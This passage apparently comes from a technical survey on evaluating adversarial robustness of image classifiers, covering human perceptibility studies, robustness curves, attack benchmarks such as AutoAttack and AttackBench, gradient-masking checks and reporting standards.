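A single learned distance can cover several kinds of change. Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks against perturbations limited by such a distance, then tested them on five kinds of attack not used in training. An image counted towards accuracy only if the network classified it correctly under all five. By this measure, the networks' accuracy was more than twice that of the next best model.

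### Designing a test with people

A tester can ask viewers which of two images has been altered, whether a single image looks altered, or what an image shows. The results can differ, because a digit covered in bright dots may be easy to read but obviously altered.

The strictest test is to show participants the altered image beside the original, so they can compare the two. In most real situations the viewer has only the altered image, so showing it alone is more realistic. It is also less sensitive, because a slight change in colour that is obvious next to the original may look natural on its own.

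Participants who know that some images are altered will look for signs of it, so their detection rate probably overestimates what unsuspecting viewers would notice. A tester can instead ask people to name the objects and only afterwards ask whether anything looked odd. This works once per person, because the second question reveals the test's purpose. Even a job advertisement for participants can hint at that purpose, so Fazlija and colleagues supply wording that avoids doing so.

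Whether people notice a change also depends on viewing time, since a brief display may hide a change that would be plain on closer study. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people images for less than a tenth of a second and found that adversarial perturbations made them choose the wrong class more often. To check that the perturbations weren't just making the pictures harder to see, the researchers also tested perturbations that had been flipped upside down. Flipping a perturbation leaves its size unchanged under every norm, but the flipped versions did not have the same effect.

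A test with single images needs unaltered ones as controls. Otherwise a participant who calls everything altered gets a perfect score. Suppose one participant flags 60% of the altered images and 55% of the clean ones, while another flags 30% and 2%. The first catches twice as many altered images but can barely tell the two kinds apart. A standard measure of the ability to tell them apart is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of altered images flagged) − Φ⁻¹(share of clean images flagged)

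where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in randomised smoothing. It is 0 for someone who guesses. Here it is 0.13 for the first participant and 1.53 for the second.

The controls should come from the same source as the altered images. Many ImageNet photographs are old, with low resolution and uneven lighting, so people may suspect tampering even in unaltered ones. Fazlija and colleagues therefore compare altered images with ordinary images from the same dataset, instead of with an ideal photograph.

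Chance performance depends on the choices offered. If every pair contains one altered image and participants must pick it, guessing gives 50%. Adding the answer "both are the same" removes that fixed baseline, because a participant who sees no difference scores 0% by saying so but about 50% by always picking an image anyway. Including some pairs of identical images would show how readily participants claim to see a difference.

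A small study can also miss a difference because it has too few data. To support a claim that a change is unnoticeable, a tester needs to show that any difference is too small to matter. Fazlija and colleagues ask people to rate how modified an image looks, and require the average ratings of altered and original images to differ by no more than a tolerance of 0.2. Suppose the measured difference is 0.1. If its confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.35, the study has found no clear difference, but it hasn't shown that the ratings match within the tolerance. An interval from 0.03 to 0.17 would show that they do, although it would also show a slight difference.

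If single ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, a tester needs about 135 ratings of each kind of image before a 90% interval for the difference between the averages can fit inside ±0.2, even when the measured averages are equal. Ratings from the same person are usually related, so the real number is higher.

*SCOOTER* also sets requirements for participants. They must identify five colour-vision test images, because colour-blind people could miss changes to colour and make an attack look better hidden than it is. They must also pass a comprehension check and attention checks. The recruiting service screens applicants without publishing the requirements, so applicants have less reason to misreport their abilities. Sessions last about 18 minutes to limit careless answers and dropouts.

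### What the tests have found

One of the earliest tests measured whether people could still read altered digits. In 2015, 349 people recruited through Mechanical Turk viewed MNIST digits, some of them altered by the saliency-map search, which turns selected pixels to full brightness. Each person saw three images and said whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. They correctly identified about 95% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with fewer than roughly 14% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more. Changes below that limit therefore usually left the digit recognisable, but the test doesn't show that they went unnoticed, since a hundred bright pixels on a small black image are easy to see.

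Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, asked whether people notice the change itself. Their perturbations target systems that answer questions about images. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups of participants. The last two rows follow from the first two:

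| | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images flagged | 27.4% | 42% |
| Clean images flagged | 6.9% | 2% |
| All images labelled correctly | 60% | 70% |
| d′ | 0.88 | 1.85 |

Measured by d′, participants could tell altered images from clean ones fairly well at 16/255, although 58% of the altered images passed, the figure Zhao and colleagues emphasise. Participants also flagged very few clean images, so they were evidently cautious about calling anything altered. A less cautious group with the same ability to tell the images apart would have flagged more images of both kinds. Halving the budget roughly halved d′, a larger drop than the flagging rates alone suggest.

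In a second test by the same researchers, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four search methods, all with an L∞ budget of 16/255. They were told that exactly half the images were perturbed and had to select 20, though all 40 were perturbed. The four methods were flagged 84%, 54%, 32% and 30% of the time. These rates had to average 50% because everyone selected half the images, so they can be used to rank the methods but don't measure how many people would notice any of them. If people had been shown only the images from the two least visible methods and told to select half, those methods would have averaged 50% instead of 31%.

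Still, people flagged AnyAttack 84% of the time and SSA-CWA 54%, even though AnyAttack's perturbations were slightly smaller on average under both L1 and L2, and the two methods had equal L∞ budgets. With only ten participants, the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap of 30 percentage points in the opposite direction to the L1 and L2 differences supports Sharif and colleagues' argument.

Side-by-side comparison gives higher detection rates. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, studied perturbations that stop image generators from learning a person's face from a few photographs. For each budget, 26 volunteers judged 30 pairs, each made up of an original and an altered face. They could answer "first", "second" or "both images are the same":

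| L∞ budget | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35.0% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the change at 4/255 is indistinguishable, because participants were right 35% of the time, close to the one in three expected from choosing randomly among three answers. That conclusion is doubtful because "the same" was never correct, so the reported 65% error rate combines "the same" answers with picks of the original image. If participants picked the altered image 35% of the time, the original 35% of the time, and "the same" for the rest, they were guessing. But if they picked the altered image 35% of the time and the original only 5%, they were right in seven of every eight cases where they claimed to see a difference.

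The result at 8/255 is easier to interpret. Even if participants had chosen the original image every time they were wrong, they would have picked the altered one 60.8% of the time and the original 39.2%. With 780 judgements per budget, a difference this large is unlikely to be luck, although judgements by the same 26 people aren't independent.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested adversarial patches, which change only one region of an image. Their 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and 82% knew about adversarial examples. Each participant saw 20 pairs of images, one clean and one altered. Half the altered images came from projected gradient descent confined to a patch, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The other half came from Dutta and Zhang's own method, which is designed to make the patch hard to see but has no fixed limit on the size of the change. Participants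 could choose the left image, the right image, "both look clean" or "both look adversarial".

They correctly identified the altered image in 94.5% of the pairs from projected gradient descent and 4.2% of the pairs from the new method, or about 265 and 12 of the 280 judgements for each. The difference is far too large to be due to the small sample, and it again shows that an L∞ limit is a poor measure of how visible a change is.

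The 4.2% by itself needs more caution. Random choice between left and right would have given 50%, so participants must have chosen one of the "both" answers almost every time. Seeing obvious patches in half the pairs may also have taught them to look for something obvious. Forcing them to pick a side could show whether they could see a faint difference they didn't think worth reporting. Still, participants rarely identified the altered image, even though they knew what to look for and had the original beside it.

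All three papers test perturbations at 16/255, with detection rates of 42% for single images, 88.3% for pairs of faces and 94.5% for one kind of patch. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the perturbations and the questions differ, but none of them supports treating 16/255 as invisible in general. For 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet photographs, the only figure is the ambiguous 35%.

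*SCOOTER* is much larger than these studies, with 346 participants and over 34,000 ratings of 3,000 real and 7,000 altered images. Fazlija and colleagues tested six methods that have no norm limit on pixel changes, three that alter colours and three that use diffusion models. All six failed the imperceptibility test. The researchers also tried GPT-4o as a substitute for people, and it consistently flagged altered images from four of the six methods. Such a model could therefore reject some obvious failures before a human study, but passing its check wouldn't show that people can't see a change.

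Their review of earlier work on such methods found that many papers didn't assess image quality at all, and others used only automated measures. Studies with human participants often left out details such as who took part, how the researchers chose the sample size, or whether they checked that people were paying attention. When a method has no norm limit, these assessments are the only evidence that the change is hard to see.

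### Small changes that sway people

People can respond to a perturbation without seeing it as tampering. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of altered images and asked which looked more like a given class. For example, participants might see two pictures of the same vase, one perturbed to make a network classify it as a cat and the other as a truck, and be asked which looked more like a cat.

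Neither picture looks like a cat, so participants would choose each one half the time if the perturbations had no effect on people. They chose the picture perturbed towards the named class more than half the time, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 brightness steps out of 255. They had as much time as they wanted, so the effect doesn't depend on brief displays.

The effect was small. The forced choice measures a slight preference, so the result doesn't mean that people mistook the vase for a cat, whereas a classifier can switch to the wrong class with high confidence. The result still shows that people and networks share some sensitivity to these patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute this to statistical regularities in natural images that both detect, rather than to details of a particular network. This fits the view that some adversarial perturbations contain real information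 about the target class.

A detection test can support the claim that nobody noticed the change, but not the claim that the change had no effect on people.

### Screening by software

Software that screens inputs can also detect a perturbation, but many detectors that worked well against existing perturbations failed against ones designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner found this for all ten detectors they examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Tramèr explains why robust detectors should be rare. He proves that a detector robust within a distance ε could be turned into a classifier robust within ε/2, although running that classifier might take an impractical amount of computation. For most of the published detectors he checked, the claimed results would imply a classifier far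 more robust than any known, which is a reason to doubt the claims. A detection rate therefore needs the same scrutiny as robust accuracy, including a search for perturbations that also evade the detector.

### Attackers who don't need to hide

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) question whether undetectability matters much for security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they looked for realistic attacks in which the altered input must be indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face has no observer to deceive. People who upload pirated films need them to stay watchable, but the audience doesn't mind if the picture looks odd.

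In cases like these, the attacker can choose from a much larger set of inputs than any small ε allows. A defence that works only against small perturbations may then offer little protection, and good results within the usual budget can make a system seem more secure than it is. Gilmer and colleagues want researchers who claim a security benefit to state what the attacker can change, what the attacker wants, and who might be watching.

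The objection is weaker if the aim is to test a model. The larger set of changes includes the small ones, so a model that fails on small perturbations isn't robust to the larger set either, though a model that passes may still fail on larger changes. Small perturbations also make errors easy to identify, because the correct label is normally that of the original image. With larger changes, someone may have to decide the correct label for each altered image.

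For this purpose, the perturbation only has to preserve the true class, so the tester should ask people what the altered image shows, as the 2015 digit test did. Whether people can tell that the image was altered matters only if the claim is that the change is hidden.

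## Reporting effectiveness against size

A minimum-norm search on 1,000 images produces one distance per image, and the tester needs to summarise these distances so that readers can compare models.

### From distances to a curve

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of inputs whose distance is greater than ε:

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with dᵢ > ε) / N

Here dᵢ is the distance found for the i-th input and N is the number of inputs. An input the model already misclassifies has a distance of 0, so ρ(0) is the model's ordinary accuracy. If the search fails on an input, its distance counts as infinite. Plotting ρ(ε) against ε gives the robustness–perturbation curve.

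Suppose a tester tries the same five inputs on two models under L∞. The smallest successful changes, in 255ths, are 1, 2, 9, 10 and 12 for model A and 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7 for model B:

| ε × 255 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Model B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

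At 4/255, robust accuracy is 60% for A and 100% for B. At 8/255, it is still 60% for A but 0% for B. A tester who reports only the 4/255 result will recommend B, and one who reports only the 8/255 result will recommend A. The curves show that small perturbations fool A on two inputs and only larger ones fool it on the other three, while B is fooled on all of its inputs at about the same perturbation size.

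The area under a curve equals the average distance, because each input adds a strip of height 1/N and width dᵢ. In units of 1/255, the area is 6.8 for A and 6.2 for B. By this measure A is slightly better, although B does at least as well at every budget below 6/255.

Some papers report a success rate instead. *AttackBench* defines it as the share of all inputs with a distance of at most ε, which is 1 − ρ(ε). This includes inputs that the model misclassified before any perturbation. If a model has 90% ordinary accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, the success rate is 55% with those inputs included and 50% without them.

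A fixed-budget search can also produce a curve if the tester repeats it at different budgets. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) uses a binary search on ε, with 20 gradient steps per trial and a step size of 0.15ε for most experiments. With any search, the curve is an upper bound on the true one, because a better search can only find smaller distances.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

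Most published results give a single point on the curve, usually measured with AutoAttack, a set of four searches that Croce and Hein designed to need no tuning. It runs two versions of Auto-PGD (one with cross-entropy, one with the DLR loss), then Fast Adaptive Boundary, then the gradient-free Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

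Later searches skip any image on which an earlier one has fooled the model, so robust models take longer to test. Scionis and colleagues measured an average of 195 queries per image on a network with no robustness and 7,566 on one with 77.1% robust accuracy. These figures imply nearly 10,000 queries for each image on which every search fails.

Each RobustBench table ranks models by robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget. It lists the AutoAttack result beside the best known robust accuracy, which is lower if another attack has fooled the model on more inputs. It also marks models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

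The highest figure for CIFAR-10 comes from outside that ranking. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), report results for a large vision transformer that they trained partly on computer-generated images. These are the best figures:

| Test | Source | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | RobustBench, 2 April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
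| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025 | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | RobustBench, 3 April 2026 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025 | 82.45% | 44.07% |

The researchers measured the transformer's results themselves with AutoAttack, and the April table for CIFAR-10 doesn't list the model. RobustBench lists a network that kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but another search lowered that figure to 73.10%.

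*VanillaBench* compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, which robust accuracy alone can't do. It finds that adversarial training still substantially reduces ordinary accuracy.

### For and against a single budget

If every paper reports accuracy at a single budget, such as 8/255, under the same four searches, a reader can rank models from different groups without rerunning anything. RobustBench acknowledges the value of adaptive evaluations, in which researchers design a search for one particular defence, but points out that these take a lot of time and can't be standardised.

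Testing at a fixed ε also takes little computation, because the search can stop as soon as it fools the model. Sometimes the application determines the budget. If a sensor's errors never exceed 2/255, robust accuracy at 2/255 is the relevant measure, and a model that does better at 8/255 has no advantage. This argument applies only when the budget comes from a real threat or source of error, though, and the customary budgets don't.

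In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues reject reporting at a single budget. They found no rigorous justification in earlier work for the usual L∞ value. They prefer to report the distance for each input, which also shows which inputs a model handles worst. They suggest that the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy may be another case of crossing curves, in which an ordinary network is more accurate at ε = 0 and an adversarially trained one is more accurate at the usual budget.

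They also show how a poorly chosen budget can make a test uninformative. Earlier work had used a budget of 0.5 under a perceptual distance. On one adversarially trained network, they found a much smaller successful change for each of the 85 images they tried. A good search at 0.5 would therefore give 0% robust accuracy on those images and would not show how close the network came to resisting.

Liang and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that robust accuracy is less reliable than the distance because many different perturbations within a generous budget fool the model. But robust accuracy depends only on whether *some* perturbation within ε works, so it doesn't matter which one a search returns. Different searches do tend to find different kinds of perturbation, some dense and some sparse, and each can miss what another finds. This is a reason to combine searches whether one reports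 robust accuracy or the distance.

### Scoring the searches themselves

*AttackBench* compares searches by the curves they produce. Its program counts every forward and backward pass through the model and stops a search after 2,000 passes, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. It then takes the smallest successful change found so far, even if the search would have returned a later, larger one. For a fixed-budget search, it also looks for the smallest ε that works on each image.

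The true smallest distances are unknown, so the benchmark uses the smallest distance that any of its searches found for each image. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the curve from these best distances reaches zero. The score of a search on one model is then

(ρ(0) · ε₀ − area for this search) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area for the best distances)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. A search that always finds the best distance scores 1, and one that finds nothing up to ε₀ scores 0.

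Model A's best distances are 1, 2, 9, 10 and 12, which give an area of 6.8. If another search finds 1, 3, 9, 12 and 14, its area is 7.4, counting the 14 as 12. Its score is (12 − 7.4) / (12 − 6.8), or about 0.88. The search's overall score is the average of its scores on several models.

The tests covered 102 implementations of 20 methods on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. The best scores on CIFAR-10 were 98.4% under L0, 93.2% under L1, 92.9% under L2 and 97.6% under L∞. Nearly all the leading methods use only the gradient's direction, not its size, and none of the top-ranked ones keeps a fixed step size.

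A method's name is not enough to judge how strong a search was, because the same method could score very differently depending on who had programmed it. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. The toolbox starts the search from five random points by default instead of one, which used up the 2,000 queries before the search could try smaller budgets. Under L∞ on ImageNet, the original, which used cross-entropy, scored 39.1%, and another library's version, which used the DLR loss, scored 97%. Some programs also contained errors, including one that crashed unless every image was misclassified at the start.

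The cap also affects the ranking. Carlini and Wagner's method normally takes many thousands of steps, and the researchers shortened it to fit into 2,000 queries. A low score under the cap doesn't show that a method would do badly with more queries.

### Combining searches within a query budget

No search scored 100%, so a combination should do better than any single search. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended AttackBench's approach to combinations. They used seven minimum-norm solvers: FMN, DDN, ALMA, their own version of Auto-PGD, two primal–dual methods, and σ-zero, which handles only L0. They tested 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each.

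Every solver could use up to 1,000 queries per run. Most could also restart from five random points, and all could target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. For each image, the smallest distance found in any run defines the attack frontier. The Attack Optimality Index scores a search or a combination against this frontier, using the same formula as AttackBench.

Running everything would cost far too much for routine use, so a program chooses a cheaper combination:

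1. Start with no queries for any solver.
2. For each possible increase in one solver's queries, compute the gain in the average index per added query.
3. Make the increase with the largest gain.
4. Repeat until the query budget runs out or nothing helps.

The researchers ran this on 17 models and recorded the combinations at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They then tested those combinations on the other 13 models. The average index differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, so the combinations weren't tailored to the models used to choose them.

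AutoAttack doesn't return distances. To compare it, the researchers ran it at ten budgets per model and drew straight lines between the results. Here is how the combinations with 12,000 queries did on the 13 models:

| Norm | At least as good as AutoAttack over the curve | At least as good at the customary ε | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Queries used by AutoAttack at that ε |
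|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower | 219 to 3,682 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower | 372 to 7,006 |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher | 192 to 6,691 |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger search. Under L2, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack at the customary budget on all 13 models with only 4,000 queries. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 16.8% under the combination with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000.

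Under L∞, the norm used in most published rankings, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger at the customary ε, fooling an average of two more images in 1,000. It also used fewer than 12,000 queries in every case. But the combination produces a whole curve in one run, while AutoAttack has to be rerun for each point. Under L0, where there is no AutoAttack result for comparison, the index was between 98.1% and 99.8% on the 13 models.

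More queries can only lower a model's curve, so Scionis and colleagues recommend rejecting a new model after 4,000 queries if its curve is already below an established model's curve after 12,000. This saves computation, but a stronger search could still lower the established model's measured curve below the new model's.

### How rankings shift with the budget

The researchers define a defence frontier to rank models without choosing an ε. For each image, the frontier uses the largest distance that any model in the set achieves. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier.

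If the distances for models A and B refer to the same five images in the same order, the frontier consists of 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12, which average 8.4. The index is 6.8/8.4, or 81%, for A and 6.2/8.4, or 74%, for B.

The frontier reaches zero only at the largest distance in the whole set, so each model's area covers its complete curve and equals its average distance. Ranking models by the index therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average distance. Adding a very robust model would lower the other models' indices but wouldn't change their order.

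The index gives every ε equal weight, which is still a choice about ε. A few images with very large distances can raise a model's average, even if people would no longer agree on the class at those distances. As the researchers acknowledge, an average also doesn't distinguish robustness to small changes from robustness to large ones.

Model rankings under AutoAttack changed a lot as ε varied. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under L∞ all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of this movement is expected, because at ε = 0 the models are ranked by ordinary accuracy. Sampling error adds to it, because a robust accuracy near 50% measured on 1,000 images is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way.

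How much the customary budget distorts the ranking depends on the norm. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, ranking models by AutoAttack at 8/255 gives almost the same order as ranking them by the index. The most visible difference is that the model in third place at 8/255 is first by the index. The researchers found only one pair of models under L∞ whose order reversed beyond the customary budget.

The two rankings differ much more under L2. A network trained against L1 perturbations ranks 14th of 20 at ε = 0.5 but third by the index, and one trained against three norms at once rises from 16th to seventh. Both lose accuracy more slowly than the models they overtake as ε grows. For these models, accuracy at a single budget is a fair summary under L∞ but not under L2.

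The choice of norm can matter even more. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first under L∞ is in the bottom half under each of the other three norms. Rankings depend less on the norm on ImageNet, where three models from the same research group rank near the top under all four.

Scionis and colleagues name three limits. The main one is that both indices are relative. An attack index of 99% means that a combination comes close to the best result of these seven solvers, which may all miss the same perturbations, and a defence index depends on which models are in the set. Second, building the frontier requires running every solver on the reference models, and the figures of 4,000 to 12,000 queries don't include those runs. Third, all seven solvers follow gradients, so the results can't be trusted for a model whose gradients are misleading. AutoAttack is partly protected against this problem because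 it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

### Checks that expose a weak search

A tester can detect many weak searches without knowing the true distances. Carlini and colleagues recommended several such checks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

**An attack's success rate should approach 100% as ε grows without limit.** With no size limit, a search is allowed to turn any image into a picture of another class, so any failure is a fault in the search. In *AttackBench*, one implementation of the Brendel–Bethge attack fooled CIFAR-10 networks on only 42.9% of images under L∞ with no limit on ε, while other searches reached 100% on the same networks. Under L∞ with ten equally common classes, a tester can apply this check at ε = 0.5. At that size, every image can be changed to the same uniform grey, which a classifier assigns to a single class, so robust accuracy above 10%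 is a sign of a weak search.

**The success rate should not fall as ε grows.** If a search succeeds on 60% of images at 4/255 but 55% at 8/255, the run at 8/255 is missing changes that the run at 4/255 found. This check requires a separate run at each budget. If the curve is computed from one distance per image, the success rate can never fall, so the curve would hide the problem.

**An iterative search should succeed more often than a one-step search.** Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, *AttackBench* gives the fast gradient sign method a score of 62.9% and the basic iterative method 94.6%. The two can do equally well on a linear classifier. If the one-step search does better on a neural network, the step size may be wrong, or the gradient may point in unhelpful directions.

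A related check compares searches with and without gradients. A gradient gives a search more information, so a search without one shouldn't succeed more often. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence listed on RobustBench, had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. One more run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced this to 7.40%.

*Auto-ART* (2026) automates this screening before the main test. One of its checks compares searches with and without access to the model's internals and applies a threshold of 0.15 to the difference between their results. It also tests several budgets under L1, L2 and L∞, because a result for one norm may not reveal a failure under another.

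### When gradients mislead

Some defences had high reported robustness because they disrupted the gradient that the search relied on. Suppose a designer defends the four-feature classifier by rounding each feature to the nearest 0.1 before classification. The input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) is unchanged by rounding and still scores 0.5. But a tiny change to any feature no longer affects the score, so the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent from this input never moves, so it finds no adversarial example at any ε.

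The classifier is no more robust than before. Changing every feature by slightly more than 0.05 in the usual directions turns the rounded input into (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4), which scores −0.5 and flips the label. Without rounding, the smallest L∞ change that flipped the label was also 0.05.

A tester can find this change by keeping the rounding when computing the score but treating its slope as 1 when computing the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation. The tester can also search on the model without the added component, then test the resulting perturbations on the full model.

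RobustBench records a case in which AutoAttack overestimated robustness. Researchers added a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The original network had 66.56% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack measured 71.28% with the block, an apparent gain of almost 5 points. Also testing the modified network on perturbations computed on the original network lowered that figure to 64.20%.

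The same thing happened with MeanSparse, which adds a component after training to suppress small variations in the network's internal features. For this defence, the correction came from Auto-PGD with an approximate gradient:

| Added component | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
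| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, the corrected figure is below the original network's. This removes the evidence that the components help, but it doesn't prove that they do harm, because the original networks' true robustness may also be below their best known figures. AutoAttack had not revealed the problem, even with Square Attack included, so a standard set of searches can't replace a search designed for the particular defence.

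### What a report has to state

A reader can't interpret a robust accuracy without knowing how the tester obtained it. Besides the number of images, the ordinary accuracy and the exact software version, a report should state these seven things:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | the norm or other measure, the scale of the values and, for L1 and L2, the image resolution | L∞, with pixels from 0 to 1 |
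| Budget ε | every budget tested and the reason for any single one, or the full curve | curve from 0 to 16/255, with 8/255 marked for comparison |
| Goal | untargeted, or targeted with the rule for choosing the class | untargeted |
| Access to the model | gradients, scores or labels only, and whether the tester adapted the search to the defence | full access, with an approximate gradient for the rounding step |
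| Search cost | forward and backward passes per image, including restarts | at most 12,000 |
| Stopping rule | what ends a run, and which perturbation it returns | the query limit; the smallest successful change |
| Noticeability | the test with people and its result, or a statement that there was none | no test with people, so no claim that the changes are invisible |
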